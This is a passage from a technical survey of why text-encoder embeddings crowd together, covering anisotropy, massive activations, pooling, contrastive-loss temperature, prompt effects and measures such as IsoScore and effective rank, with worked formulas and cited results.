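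*Anisotropy is Not Inherent to Transformers* (Machina and Mercer, 2024) reports a direct counter-example to the claim that anisotropy is inherent. The large Pythia models have isotropic embeddings, although they are ordinary left-to-right language models with self-attention. Machina and Mercer trace this to the final layer normalisation, which training had optimised for isotropy, and report that even the anisotropic models don't develop as earlier theories predicted. The two papers may conflict less than their titles suggest, because one looked for a cone in any layer and the other found that the last step can remove it. That step matters most for sentence embeddings, since encoders normally pool the final layer.

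Other results are also evidence against a single architectural cause. *Shape of Learning*, a 2024 study from the Moscow research institute AIRI, found anisotropy close to its maximum in the middle layers of left-to-right models, whereas models that read in both directions stayed locally isotropic almost everywhere, although both kinds use self-attention. Training settings also matter. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) studied effective rank, roughly the number of directions that a set of vectors really uses. Larger batches consistently raised it and weaker weight decay (a pull of all parameters towards zero) lowered it, but neither had a consistent effect on performance. Attention probably makes a cone easy to form, and other choices determine whether it remains at the output.

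### Oversized coordinates

One large coordinate can produce high cosines by itself. If two vectors of 768 numbers both have 30 as their first coordinate and unrelated values of 1 or −1 everywhere else, the squared length of each is 900 + 767 = 1,667. Their dot product is about 900, so their cosine is about 0.54, even though 767 of the 768 coordinates are unrelated.

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) reported in *All Bark and No Bite* that one to three rogue dimensions often dominate cosine similarity in BERT and related models, and that these are usually not the dimensions that matter most to the model's behaviour. Kovaleva and colleagues (2021) found that switching off a few outlier coordinates in BERT's layer normalisation badly damages the model. The two results are in tension, though they come from different interventions. Puccetti and colleagues (2022) linked the outliers to token frequency,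 which suggests that the outliers and the drift of rare words share a cause.

More recent work focuses on massive activations, single values in a hidden state that are far larger than the rest. Sun and colleagues described them in 2024. According to *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025), they exceed typical values by a factor of a thousand to a million and are the main driver of compression, a phase in the middle of the network where hidden states occupy very few directions. Massive activations occur mainly at the first token, but also at punctuation and light words such as "the" and "of". *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) studies them in designs newer than BERT that replace most attention layers with a cheaper variant.

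How much this harms a sentence embedding depends on which layer the vectors come from and whether they are normalised before averaging. Suppose every text has 50 tokens, one of which has a value of 1,000 in the same coordinate each time, while the other 49 are vectors of length 1. The average is then 20 in that coordinate plus a remainder shorter than 1, so any two such texts have a cosine above 0.995. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) reports that in the Llama and Qwen families, massive activations occur only in intermediate layers, and normalisation turns the affected tokens into nearly constant vectors of ordinary size. Such a token has only one fiftieth of the weight in an average of the normalised vectors. Averaging the normalised output therefore mostly avoids the narrow cone produced by averaging a middle layer without normalisation.

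Using the first token's vector from a left-to-right model would be even worse. If every input starts with the same marker, every text gets exactly the same vector, because the marker's vector doesn't depend on the text after it.

A large coordinate harms a similarity ranking when it varies from text to text for reasons unrelated to meaning, but not when it barely varies. Rudman and Eickhoff's *Stable Anisotropic Regularization* discusses outlier dimensions that are exceptionally high in both magnitude and variance. Suppressing even these outliers may not be good for the model. Bernas and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that keeping or even increasing anisotropy during training can be better, and add that concentration in a few directions may be a useful form of compression that helps a model generalise.

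### What averaging does

Pooling is the last step before the embedding, and it acts on any offset left by the earlier steps. Gao and colleagues (a different group from the one that proposed the rare-word account) compared encoders on scientific abstracts and *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. They put pooling at the centre of their explanation and proved two theorems.

The first concerns a single text made of k sentences. Give each sentence a vector of length 1, average the k vectors, and let C_pair be the average cosine distance between different sentences and C_mean the average distance from a sentence to the pooled vector. Then

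C_mean = 1 − √(1 − C_pair · (k − 1)/k).

The more a text's sentences differ from one another, the less their mean vector resembles a typical sentence. This follows because the average cosine between the sentences and their mean vector equals the length of that mean vector, which the last section's identity gives in terms of the average cosine between pairs. If ten sentences are an average cosine distance of 0.1 apart, their mean vector is 0.05 from a typical sentence. If they are 0.5 apart, it is 0.26 away.

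Real encoders don't average separately computed sentence vectors, so Gao and colleagues tested whether the relation still holds. They drew groups of ten sentences from scientific abstracts (consecutive sentences, scattered sentences from one document, or random ones from the whole corpus), joined each group into one text and encoded it with bge-large. Over 600 groups, the Spearman correlation between C_pair and C_mean was 0.88. It ranged from 0.82 to 0.99 across five encoders and five corpora. The three kinds of group differ greatly in diversity, which raises the correlation, but the results still show that encoders dilute mixed texts roughly as averaging would.

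The second theorem is about the whole corpus. Gao and colleagues prove that replacing each of n vectors with the average of itself and k others, drawn at random, reduces the expected average distance between the vectors, and that a larger k reduces it further. They conclude that pooling makes a collapse inevitable.

The effect is smaller than that conclusion suggests. If distance means one minus the dot product, it drops by at most (1 − S)/n, where S is the original average cosine and n is the number of vectors. With 10,000 vectors and S = 0.5, that is 0.00005. Nearly all of the visible shrinkage occurs because averaging shortens the vectors and the cosine divides by their lengths.

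The assumption of random partners matters even more. Let each text consist of m sentences, let S be the average cosine between sentences from different texts, and let R be the average cosine between sentences of the same text. For a large corpus, the average cosine between two pooled texts is then approximately

mS / (1 + (m − 1)R).

The theorem covers the case R = S, in which a sentence is no more like its neighbours than like the rest of the corpus. Ordinary documents stick to their subject, so R is larger. With ten sentences per text and S = 0.5, the formula gives:

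| What each text contains | R | Average cosine after pooling |
|---|---|---|
| Ten random sentences | 0.5 | 0.91 |
| Ten sentences on one topic | 0.7 | 0.68 |
| One sentence repeated ten times | 1.0 | 0.50 |

If S is zero, the result is zero for any R. Pooling therefore magnifies an existing offset, sometimes strongly, but can't create one by itself, except for a small effect when texts in a small corpus happen to share sentences. Applied to tokens, the same formula turns an average cosine of 0.1 into 0.85 for texts of 50 random tokens, so a small drift in the hidden states can become a narrow cone of sentence vectors.

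Some homogeneous corpora come close to the random case. If every contract in a collection has clauses on payment, liability and termination, a payment clause may resemble the payment clauses of other contracts more than it resembles the liability clause beside it. The contracts then all contain a similar mix of dissimilar clauses. With 30 sentences and R = S = 0.5, two such contracts have an average cosine of 0.97. Pooling would cause much less crowding in a collection of short notes, each on a separate point, even if its subject were just as narrow.

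Pooling can't explain why average distances differ so much from one encoder to another when the encoders are comparably useful. E5-large and all-mpnet both average their token vectors, but Gao and colleagues measured mean distances of 0.25 for E5-large and 0.84 for all-mpnet across five corpora. Changing the corpus for a given encoder makes a smaller difference. The mean distance for bge-large ranges from 0.51 on scientific abstracts to 0.64 on Wikipedia. The most crowded corpus also varies by encoder, and is the abstracts for bge-large but *Alice* for all-mpnet.

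### Does length matter in itself?

The embeddings of long texts are often more similar to one another than those of short texts. Zhou and colleagues described this in 2025 as length-induced collapse and attributed it to attention. As Gao and colleagues summarise the argument, attention works like a low-pass filter, which keeps slow changes in a signal and removes fast ones. Each layer replaces a token's vector with a weighted average over other tokens, which preserves what the tokens have in common and reduces their differences. This filtering is stronger for longer inputs, so their embeddings become more alike.

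Gao and colleagues attribute the crowding to changes of subject within a text instead. They define semantic shift as the sum of the distances between consecutive sentences, multiplied by the average distance between all pairs of sentences. To separate its effect from that of length, they built texts of two, five and ten sentences by repeating one sentence, joining consecutive sentences, or joining random ones. With bge-large on scientific abstracts, the average distance between texts fell slowly with repetition and faster with consecutive sentences. The drop for ten random sentences was about three times the drop for ten repetitions.

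This supports the role of mixed content, but the attention account does not fully explain why repeating a sentence moved the embeddings closer together. Under pure averaging, repetition should change nothing. If the effects are additive, length alone accounts for about a third of the drop in the random texts. Repetition is an unusual way to lengthen a text, though, and attention may treat ten copies of a sentence differently from ten sentences of natural prose. Semantic shift, as defined, also depends partly on length, because its first factor is a sum that grows with each added sentence unless the sentences are identical.

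The retrieval results are harder to interpret. Gao and colleagues used 1,000 sentences as queries to check whether the nearest neighbours stayed the same when longer texts replaced the single sentences in the index. With repetition, the closest match almost always stayed the same. With ten consecutive sentences, bge-large kept it for only 42 percent of queries on the abstracts, and with ten random sentences for 57 percent. That contradicts the paper's general claim that random mixing does the most damage. Part of the loss may also come from the scoring. About ten of the longer texts contain any given query sentence, but only the one that begins with it counts as correct, so an encoder that returns any of the others scores zero despite finding the right sentence. The finding that anisotropy hurts mainly when it comes from mixed content is plausible, but this test exaggerates the damage.

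### One word in thirty

Averaging also limits how much a single word can change the embedding. Suppose two 30-word contract clauses differ in only one word, with "shall" in one and "may" in the other, and each word is a token with a fixed vector of length 1. If all the vectors are perpendicular to each other, the two averages share 29 of their 30 terms, so the cosine is 29/30 and the cosine distance is 0.033.

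An offset among the tokens makes it much smaller. If any two different words have a cosine of c, the distance between the clauses becomes

(1 − c) / (30 · (1 + 29c)).

For c = 0.5 the distance is 0.0011, one thirty-first of the previous value. The differing word still makes up a thirtieth of the clause, but most of the pooled vector is now what all words have in common. "Shall" and "may" are also more alike than two random words, which would reduce the distance further.

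Actual encoders can do better or worse than this because their token vectors depend on context. Gao and colleagues note in an appendix that the vectors being pooled already contain information from the rest of the text. Changing "shall" to "may" can therefore alter the other 29 vectors as well. If each of those has a cosine of 0.95 with its previous value, the distance in the perpendicular case rises from 0.033 to 0.082, and the surrounding words contribute more of it than the changed word does. Context can also reduce the distance, if the vectors for "shall" and "may" take in so much information from the surrounding words that they end up almost the same. Next-word training encourages a model to distinguish an obligation from a permission, since different words tend to follow, but it doesn't require that difference to affect the angle between two averages. Contrastive training can require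 this if its examples include pairs of texts that differ in this way.

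## What contrastive training spreads apart and what it leaves together

Contrastive training, which turns a raw language model into a retrieval-trained encoder, usually widens the narrow cone a great deal. Xiao and colleagues measured almost no anisotropy in the final layers of all-mpnet-base-v2 and all-MiniLM-L6-v2 on sentences from a general similarity test. Texts on one narrow subject may still stay close together, because the training compares each text only with the others in its batch, and most of those may be about something else.

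### The loss and the push on each negative

A batch consists of N pairs of matching texts, such as questions and their answers. For each question, the answers to the other N − 1 questions serve as negatives. If s₊ is the cosine between a question and its own answer, and s_j is its cosine with negative j, the loss for that question is

ℓ = −log [ exp(s₊/τ) / (exp(s₊/τ) + Σ_j exp(s_j/τ)) ]

Developers usually set the temperature, τ, well below 1. The fraction is the probability that softmax gives to the right answer, so the loss approaches zero as that probability approaches 1. The loss depends on the gaps between scores rather than their absolute values.

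*Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss* (Wang and Liu, 2020) derives how hard a training step pushes each negative away. The push on negative j is p_j/τ, where p_j is that negative's softmax probability and τ is the temperature. This push grows in proportion to exp(s_j/τ), where s_j is the negative's similarity to the anchor text, so the nearest negatives receive most of the total push. The pushes add up to the pull on the matching text.

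Wang and Liu also tested how much this weighting matters in image networks. A simpler loss that pushes every negative equally hard gave clearly worse results. When they applied the same simple loss to only the nearest negatives, the results became competitive, which suggests that an encoder learns little from distant negatives.

### Easy negatives

At a temperature of 0.05, contrastive training pushes away a same-subject negative that scores 0.80 about 22,000 times as strongly as an off-topic negative that scores 0.30. The ratio is exp((0.80 − 0.30)/0.05) = e¹⁰.

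If all 1,023 negatives are off-topic, each contributes exp(−0.55/0.05) = e⁻¹¹, or about 0.0000167, to the denominator, relative to the matching text. Together they contribute 0.017, and the loss is log(1.017), also about 0.017. Replacing one of them with the same-subject negative raises the loss to 0.33, and that text then receives 96 percent of the total push.

If texts from the same speciality rarely appear in the same batch, an encoder can therefore bring the loss close to its minimum just by telling subjects apart. Training then does little to separate texts within a speciality. Merrick (2024), in *Embedding And Clustering Your Data Can Improve Contrastive Pretraining*, makes a similar point about training speed: most random negatives contribute almost nothing to training once the encoder scores them well below the matching text.

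*Contextual Document Embeddings* (Morris and Rush, 2024) gives an example of what an encoder might learn instead. In a general training set, "NFL" is a rare and informative term, so an encoder should weight it heavily. In a collection of sports articles, nearly every text may contain it, and the same weight makes the texts look alike.

This argument is theoretical, and the loss partly counteracts the problem by giving a lot of weight to the few hard negatives that appear. If one training text in 10,000 shares the question's narrow subject, about a tenth of the batches contain such a text. With the scores above, same-subject negatives then supply about 60 percent of the total push over the course of training. If only one text in a million shares the subject, they supply less than 2 percent. The argument is therefore much stronger for rare specialities than for common ones. It may also apply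 to rare distinctions within a common speciality, such as the difference between two kinds of termination clause.

Developers don't always mix subjects at random, either. Merrick reports that two well-known encoders, Arctic Embed and Nomic Embed, were trained on batches that each came from a single source, and that Arctic Embed was then trained further on mined hard negatives. But a single source can still be very broad. The web-search collection MS MARCO, for example, covers health, finance, technology and other topics.

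Merrick's own experiment comes fairly close to a test. Merrick sorted about half a million MS MARCO pairs into ten topic clusters and trained a BERT model on batches each drawn from a single cluster. The training loss was much higher than with shuffled batches, which confirms that off-topic negatives are easy. The effect on retrieval was small and mixed. The table gives NDCG@10, multiplied by 100, for batches clustered by passage.

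| Test collection | Shuffled batches | Clustered batches |
|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO (web search) | 32.9 | 33.6 |
| FiQA (finance) | 24.1 | 25.2 |
| TREC-COVID (medical research) | 48.4 | 49.9 |
| SCIDOCS (scientific papers) | 14.1 | 13.8 |
| SciFact (scientific claims) | 57.7 | 55.8 |
| Average of 15 collections | 39.2 | 39.5 |

If easy negatives were the main reason general encoders struggle with specialised text, SciFact and SCIDOCS should have improved. The test was weak, though, because ten clusters are very coarse. The average cosine within a cluster ranged from 0.26 to 0.49, against 0.31 for the whole dataset, so two of the clusters were no tighter than random texts. Merrick suspects that FiQA gained because some clusters happened to resemble it; one was full of passages about prices.

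Morris and Rush used a finer version of the idea, building each batch from neighbouring documents. They report better retrieval, with the largest gains on collections unlike the training data. *Breaking the Batch Barrier (B3) of Contrastive Learning via Smart Batch Mining* (2025) also groups examples that are strong negatives for one another and reports gains over other ways of building batches, though for encoders that handle images as well as text.

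Harder batches risk including more false negatives, which are good answers that training treats as negatives because nobody labelled them. False negatives are more common among close neighbours. Morris and Rush cite an earlier estimate that such texts make up over 70 percent of the top passages retrieved for MS MARCO queries. Their method drops any negative that a simpler encoder scores clearly above the labelled answer, and they found this step critical to accuracy.

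None of these experiments measured whether the texts of a speciality moved apart. A direct test would train two encoders that differ only in how often texts from one speciality share a batch, then compare the cosines and rankings within that speciality. Researchers could also measure distances at checkpoints saved during ordinary training. If the argument is right, distances between subjects should grow early, while distances within a rare subject should stall once the loss is low. For an existing encoder with public training data, they could check whether the specialities with the fewest training texts are the most crowded.

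### Alignment, uniformity and the spectrum

Two papers from 2020 and 2021 shaped how researchers describe the geometry of contrastive training. Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, defined alignment as the average distance between the embeddings of matching items, usually squared. Their measure of uniformity, in its most common form, is

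log of the average of exp(−2‖u − v‖²)

over random pairs of embeddings u and v. Unlike average cosine, it is lowest only when the vectors spread evenly over the sphere.

Wang and Isola proved that as the number of negatives grows without limit, the contrastive loss minus the logarithm of that number approaches the sum of two terms. The first is lowest when matching items have identical embeddings, and the second when the embeddings are uniformly distributed, if the encoder can achieve that.

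When the whole training distribution is spread uniformly over a sphere in many dimensions, the texts of one speciality can't be tightly packed. Suppose a subject accounts for one text in 10,000 and occupies the smallest patch of the sphere that perfect uniformity allows. In 768 dimensions, that patch extends about 82 degrees from its centre, and the average cosine between its texts is about 0.02. If the encoder effectively uses only 30 dimensions, the patch extends about 52 degrees and the average cosine is about 0.42.

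An encoder that fully minimised the loss would therefore spread out specialised texts too. When a real encoder leaves them crowded, the likely reasons are that training, with finite batches and finite time, ended well short of that minimum, that the encoder uses few directions of the embedding space, or that the training data hardly covered the subject.

In *SimCSE*, Gao, Yao and Chen (2021) passed each of a million Wikipedia sentences through BERT twice, with different random parts of the network switched off each time, and used the two results as a matching pair for training. The average Spearman correlation over seven similarity tests rose from 56.70 for averaged BERT vectors to 76.25. A version trained on labelled sentence pairs, with contradictory sentences as hard negatives, reached 81.57.

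Gao, Yao and Chen also argued that contrastive training flattens the spectrum of the embeddings, meaning that it spreads them more evenly over the available directions. The dot products of m embeddings of length 1 form a square table, and training against the negatives tends to reduce the sum of its entries. If every entry is positive, that sum is an upper bound on the table's largest eigenvalue, which measures how strongly the embeddings concentrate along one direction. The eigenvalues always add up to m, so if the largest falls, others must rise.

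The bound is too loose to prove this. The m diagonal entries are all 1, so if the other entries are positive, the sum is greater than m. But the largest eigenvalue can't exceed m, because the eigenvalues are nonnegative and add up to m. The sum equals m²‖μ‖², so it measures the offset. The argument is therefore a good reason to expect a shorter mean vector, but it doesn't show whether the remaining variance is even. In the earlier example of a cloud with four positions, the sum is zero and one direction still dominates.

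The claim that contrastive training flattens the spectrum of embeddings is better supported by measurements than by the proof. Gao, Yao and Chen observed flatter spectra after training. Xiao and colleagues found that contrastive training of MPNet cut the largest coordinate's share of the similarity from 55 percent to 0.5 percent. They suspect that the proof holds only near a well-chosen temperature.

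### Temperature

Lowering the temperature concentrates the push on the nearest negatives, but it also reduces the gap an encoder needs to reach a low loss. The table repeats the earlier example at four temperatures. Its last column gives the gap needed for a loss of 0.017, measured between the matching text and 1,023 equally distant negatives.

| Temperature | Push at 0.80 relative to push at 0.30 | Gap needed |
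|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | about 5 × 10²¹ | 0.11 |
| 0.05 | 22,000 | 0.55 |
| 0.1 | 148 | 1.10 |
| 0.4 | 3.5 | 4.40 (impossible) |

At a temperature of 0.4, the encoder can't reach that loss, because two cosines can differ by at most 2. At 0.01, if the matching text scores 0.85, off-topic texts only need to score as low as 0.74. At this low temperature, training that starts from a narrow cone can therefore reach a low loss without widening the cone much.

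This agrees with how the developers of the E5 encoders explain their high, narrow scores. According to the model card for *e5 large*, the cause is a training temperature of 0.01. A user called karmiq, in *Embeddings and Cosine Similarity*, a public discussion thread, compared the word "cat" with three others using a multilingual E5 encoder and a multilingual MiniLM encoder:

| Compared with "cat" | E5 | MiniLM |
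|---|---|---|
| mouse | 0.897 | 0.313 |
| house | 0.883 | 0.264 |
| clock | 0.872 | 0.039 |

The order is the same in both columns, although E5's scores span a range about a tenth as wide. An E5 developer replied that encoders from the sentence-transformers library, such as this MiniLM, use a temperature of 0.05 by default. The developer said that a lower temperature narrows the range of scores but had improved ranking in preliminary experiments, and gave no figures.

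Xiao and colleagues reached a similar view of temperature through algebra and experiment. If the matching text has a cosine of 1, pushing the negatives to −1 at temperature 0.05 gives the same loss as pushing them only to 0 at 0.025. They trained MPNet on 314,000 sentence pairs at temperatures of 0.025, 0.05 and 0.1, and the higher temperatures gave a lower average cosine between random tokens. In a wider search, temperatures that were too low left the model more anisotropic than it was before contrastive training.

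Wang and Liu found that lower temperatures gave more uniform embeddings in image networks on several standard datasets, because the strong push on close neighbours thinned out the crowded regions. *Effective Post-Training Embedding Compression via Temperature Control in Contrastive Training*, by Dinu, Barrett and colleagues (2025), tested text encoders at temperatures from 0.04 to 0.4 and found no steady relation with uniformity. Its measure of uniformity rose between 0.04 and 0.06 and then slowly fell.

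| Measure | τ = 0.04 | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions holding 95% of the variance | 654 | 623 | 430 |
| Retrieval score | 46.7 | 45.9 | 38.6 |

These results conflict less if we separate the two forms of anisotropy. Dinu and colleagues counted directions with principal component analysis, which subtracts the mean first and so removes any offset. A low temperature may therefore leave the offset in place, as in E5, while spreading the variance around the mean over more directions. The starting point probably matters too, because a language model's embeddings begin contrastive training in a narrow cone and an image network's may not. No single experiment has varied all these factors together, so this explanation remains a hypothesis.

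Low temperatures seem better for retrieval, even though they give a narrow range of scores. In the experiments by Dinu and colleagues, retrieval got steadily worse as the temperature rose, while clustering improved from 34.1 at 0.04 to 37.7 at 0.1. *Advancing Vietnamese Information Retrieval with Learning Objective and Benchmark* (2025) reports that retrieval performance fell significantly between 0.1 and 0.4. Finding the right clause among hundreds of similar ones is closer to retrieval than to clustering, so an encoder whose narrow scores look worse may well work better on a homogeneous corpus.

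Wang and Liu warn, however, that a very low temperature concentrates nearly all the repulsion on one or two neighbours. These are often texts that really are similar, and separating them damages the structure of the embeddings. In the extreme case, where only the nearest negative counted, their networks learned nothing useful. False negatives make the problem worse, and they may be especially common in specialised training data, where several passages can answer the same question.

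### The same texts under different prompts

Many recent encoders accept a prompt, a short instruction that describes the task and precedes the text. In *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings*, Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2025) embedded the same 10,000 English Wikipedia passages under different prompts. For each prompt, they estimated the intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent ways in which neighbouring embeddings vary. A typical clustering prompt was an instruction to identify the topic of a Reddit post. The similarity prompt was "Retrieve semantically similar text".

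| Encoder | Clustering | Retrieval, queries | Retrieval, passages | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gte-Qwen2 | 10.8 | 31.9 | 35.9 | 38.5 |
| E5-mistral | 13.0 | 51.4 | 36.7 | 34.1 |
| SFR-Embedding-2 | 16.3 | 81.4 | 35.1 | 41.7 |
| nomic-embed-text | 26.3 | 34.7 | 33.8 | 32.8 |

The first three are built on language models with about seven billion parameters, and the prompt changes their geometry far more than it changes that of nomic-embed-text, which has 137 million. For gte-Qwen2, the evenness of the variance (on a scale from 0 to 1) also dropped from about 0.08 under retrieval and similarity prompts to 0.006 under clustering prompts. The encoder and the texts stayed the same, so these differences come from the prompt alone.

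Tsukagoshi and Sasano then kept only the first 128 of the 3,584 numbers in gte-Qwen2's embeddings. The clustering score fell only from 68.4 to 67.5, but the retrieval score fell from 69.2 to 62.2. With only eight numbers, classification still scored 85.7, while retrieval dropped to 4.8. Sorting texts into broad groups evidently needs much less of the embedding than picking out one text does.

On a homogeneous corpus, a prompt for identifying the topic may therefore be a poor choice, because every text has the same topic and the encoder may discard the details that distinguish them. A retrieval or similarity prompt is a better starting point for finding individual texts, even if the corpus will also need clustering later. A clustering prompt that specifies the relevant distinction, such as the type of obligation in a contract clause, might still work well, because a few directions are enough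 if they capture that distinction.

This advice goes beyond what the experiments tested. Tsukagoshi and Sasano paired each task with its own prompts, so they didn't measure retrieval with a clustering prompt. They used broad encyclopedia text, didn't examine how the results vary by domain, and say they don't know why the prompts have this effect. One possible explanation is that training examples with clustering prompts treat texts on the same topic as matches, which trains the encoder to ignore their differences. Neither of their measures is affected by an offset shared by all the embeddings, so a prompt with a higher intrinsic dimension could still produce a narrow score range.

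The choice of prompt is easy to test, because a new prompt requires new embeddings but no training. Someone with a few dozen queries and known answers from the corpus can embed a sample under each prompt and compare the rankings.

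## How to detect collapse on a corpus

People often say that an encoder has "collapsed" on a corpus when all the similarity scores look alike. Whether and how the vectors crowd together can be measured from the embeddings alone. Checking that the scores still rank texts correctly also requires some pairs or groups of texts whose relation is already known.

In the formulas below, a corpus has n embeddings of D numbers each, scaled to length 1, and μ is their mean vector.

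### Measuring the offset

The simplest diagnostic is the distribution of cosines between random pairs of different texts. *IsoScore* samples 100,000 pairs to estimate it. For a large corpus, the average is almost exactly ‖μ‖², so only the spread requires sampling. With an average of 0.85, a score of 0.90 is unremarkable if the standard deviation is 0.05 and exceptional if it is 0.005.

The mean vector is also useful for examining single documents. The dot product μ · x varies from document to document when they share the offset unequally, and unequal shares can reverse a ranking. A little algebra gives the fraction of the variance in random-pair scores that comes from this inequality:

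2 · Var(μ · x) / Var(cos)

If the standard deviation is 0.010 for the dot products and 0.020 for the cosines, the fraction is a half. Half of the variation in scores reflects how close the texts lie to the mean, and the other half depends on which two texts are paired.

Neither the average cosine nor ‖μ‖ detects a dominant direction. In *A Cluster-based Approach for Improving Isotropy in Contextual Embedding Space*, Rajaee and Pilehvar (2021) sorted GPT-2's token vectors into clusters and subtracted each cluster's mean. The remaining vectors lay mostly along one line, but half pointed one way and half the other, so the average cosine was near zero.

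### Measuring the spread

Most other diagnostics start from the covariance matrix

C = average of (x − μ)(x − μ)ᵀ

The covariance matrix has the variance of each coordinate on its diagonal. Its eigenvalues λ₁ to λ_D are the variances along the principal directions, which are perpendicular axes that follow the shape of the cloud, ordered from largest variance to smallest. Dividing each eigenvalue by the sum of all the eigenvalues gives the variance shares p₁ to p_D.

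Measures based on C don't change when the same vector c is added to every embedding, because the mean also shifts by c and (x + c) − (μ + c) = x − μ. The shares also don't depend on the size of the cloud, because they are fractions of its total variance. A corpus with an average cosine of 0.99 can therefore have variance spread perfectly evenly across directions.

Some software doesn't subtract the mean, so it analyses C + μμᵀ instead of C. For unit vectors, the leading direction of this uncentred matrix has a share of at least ‖μ‖². If the average cosine is 0.98, the software will therefore report at least 98 percent of the "variance" in one direction, however evenly the texts spread around their mean.

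The largest variance share comes in two versions, one for coordinates and one for principal directions:

largest coordinate share = max C_jj / (C₁₁ + … + C_DD)

largest principal share = p₁

The coordinate version is quick to compute and finds rogue dimensions, but it misses a dominant direction that runs diagonally across the coordinates. For example, if two coordinates each have variance 1 and their covariance is 0.8, each accounts for half of the total variance, but the diagonal direction between them accounts for 90 percent.

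Parupudi classifies an encoder as crowded if one coordinate holds more than 1 percent of the variance, and found that this share predicts how much other similarity measures improve on cosine. A small embedding crosses this cut-off more easily than a large one, because 1 percent is about 4 times an even share with 384 coordinates and 41 times with 4,096.

### Counting the directions in use

Two formulas turn the whole list of variance shares into a number of directions:

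participation ratio = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + … + p_D²)

effective rank = exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i)

The participation ratio and the effective rank both equal D if all shares are equal, and 1 if a single direction has the entire share. For shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the squares add up to 0.52, so the participation ratio is 1/0.52, or about 1.9. The effective rank is about 2.6.

The participation ratio and the effective rank can differ much more when there are many small shares. If one direction holds half of the variance and 500 others hold 0.1 percent each, the participation ratio is 4 and the effective rank is 45. The participation ratio mostly reflects the dominant direction, while the effective rank also gives weight to the 500 small ones, which may well contain the details that separate similar texts. Some software computes the shares for effective rank from singular values, which are the square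 roots of the eigenvalues. The four shares above then give 3.6 instead of 2.6, so figures from different papers are comparable only if they use the same formula.

*IsoScore* proposes a score from 0 to 1 for how evenly a cloud uses its space. The calculation has four steps:

1. Rotate the data to its principal directions and list the D variances.
2. Rescale that list, treated as a vector, to length √D.
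3. Measure its distance from a list of D ones, and divide by √(2(D − √D)), the largest distance possible. The result is the isotropy defect, δ.
4. Compute the score as ((D − δ²(D − √D))² − D) / (D(D − 1)).

The formula simplifies a great deal. The squared distance in step 3 works out as 2D − 2√(D · PR), where PR is the participation ratio, and putting that into step 4 leaves

IsoScore = (PR − 1) / (D − 1)

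The score is therefore the participation ratio on a different scale, and reporting both adds no information. For the four shares above, the score is 0.31. The paper compared IsoScore with four other measures on six requirements, such as being unaffected by the mean and by rotation, and only IsoScore met all six. The participation ratio wasn't among the four, but it would have done equally well apart from its scale.

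IsoScore divides by D − 1, where D is the number of embedding dimensions, and this makes large embeddings look worse. Tsukagoshi and Sasano report an IsoScore for queries of 0.202 under E5-large, which has 1,024 dimensions, and 0.078 under gte-Qwen2, which has 3,584. These scores correspond to about 208 directions in use for E5-large and about 280 for gte-Qwen2. The division may therefore partly explain their finding that larger models have lower scores. Under a clustering prompt, gte-Qwen2 drops to about 22 directions, a loss of spread by either measure.

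### Four Turkish encoders

A count of directions has little to do with the offset, as is clear from Yılmaz, Taşdemir and Gözay (2026), in *MoganBert-TR*. They ran the same 400 sentences through four Turkish language models, without training for similarity, and averaged the token vectors.

| Encoder | Mean cosine of random pairs | Effective rank | Largest variance share |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoganBert-TR | 0.984 | 117.9 | 8.2% |
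| TabiBERT | 0.941 | 125.1 | 6.8% |
| ModernBERT-TR | 0.923 | 125.5 | 9.2% |
| BERTurk | 0.785 | 126.8 | 6.3% |

For unit vectors, these cosines mean that BERTurk's embeddings have about 13 times as much variance around their mean as MoganBert-TR's. The effective ranks differ by only 8 percent, so the four models look equivalent by that measure, even though MoganBert-TR looks far worse than BERTurk by cosine alone. Ranking the models by largest variance share gives another order, with ModernBERT-TR at the top.

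The sample probably makes the effective ranks look more alike than they are, because the centred embeddings of 400 sentences can span at most 399 directions, even if the encoder uses more.

### Intrinsic dimension from nearest neighbours

Intrinsic dimension describes the cloud at close range. The TwoNN method, which Tsukagoshi and Sasano used for their comparison of prompts, needs only two distances per text: r₁ to its nearest neighbour and r₂ to its second nearest. In a space of d dimensions, the number of points within a radius r grows like r to the power d. The more dimensions there are, the sooner the second neighbour follows the first. The probability that r₂/r₁ exceeds a value m is m to the power −d, which leads to the estimate

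d = n / Σ ln(r₂/r₁)

with the sum running over all n texts. At the 38.5 dimensions that gte-Qwen2 has under a similarity prompt, the second neighbour is typically 1.8 percent farther away than the first. At the 10.8 dimensions it has under a clustering prompt, the typical difference is 6.6 percent.

This estimate doesn't detect an offset that all texts share equally, because the offset shrinks every distance by the same factor, which cancels out of the ratio. It can also miss a dominant direction, because a cloud stretched along one axis may still be evenly spread at the scale of a point and its two closest neighbours. For BERT-large, the estimate and IsoScore rank the pooling methods in opposite order. The first-token vectors have a higher intrinsic dimension than the mean-pooled vectors (20.8 against 17.6), but only about 20 directions by participation ratio, against about 100 for mean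 pooling.

Near-duplicates can distort the dimension estimate, especially in homogeneous corpora, where many documents come from templates. Suppose a text has a near-copy at a distance of 0.01 and its next neighbour at 0.5. The logarithm of the ratio between these distances is 3.9, about as much as 137 ordinary texts contribute in total in a 35-dimensional cloud. If 1 percent of the texts have such a copy, the estimated dimension falls from 35 to about 15. Implementations commonly discard the largest ratios to limit this error, but removing the copies first is safer.

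Local intrinsic dimension is computed around each point separately. *Less is More* (2025) tracks it across datasets and stages of training as a label-free way to follow the effects of fine-tuning.

### Clusters that global numbers hide

In *Isotropy in the Contextual Embedding Space*, Cai, Huang and colleagues (2021) asked why language models work well even though their vectors seem nearly identical. They found isolated clusters and low-dimensional manifolds (curved surfaces within the larger space) among the vectors, and argued that isotropy exists even though the vectors occupy a narrow cone. *On Isotropy Calibration of Transformers* (2021) interprets this as evidence that the space is locally isotropic, so the models may already use its full capacity.

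A single number for the whole corpus can be misleading when the texts form clusters. In an invented example, the difference between the centres of two equal-sized clusters accounts for 90 percent of the variance, and the points inside each cluster spread evenly over 100 directions. The participation ratio is 1.2 for the whole corpus, which looks like total collapse, but 100 within either cluster. If one cluster is invoices and the other is contracts, the low overall ratio reflects a real difference between document types and is not a fault.

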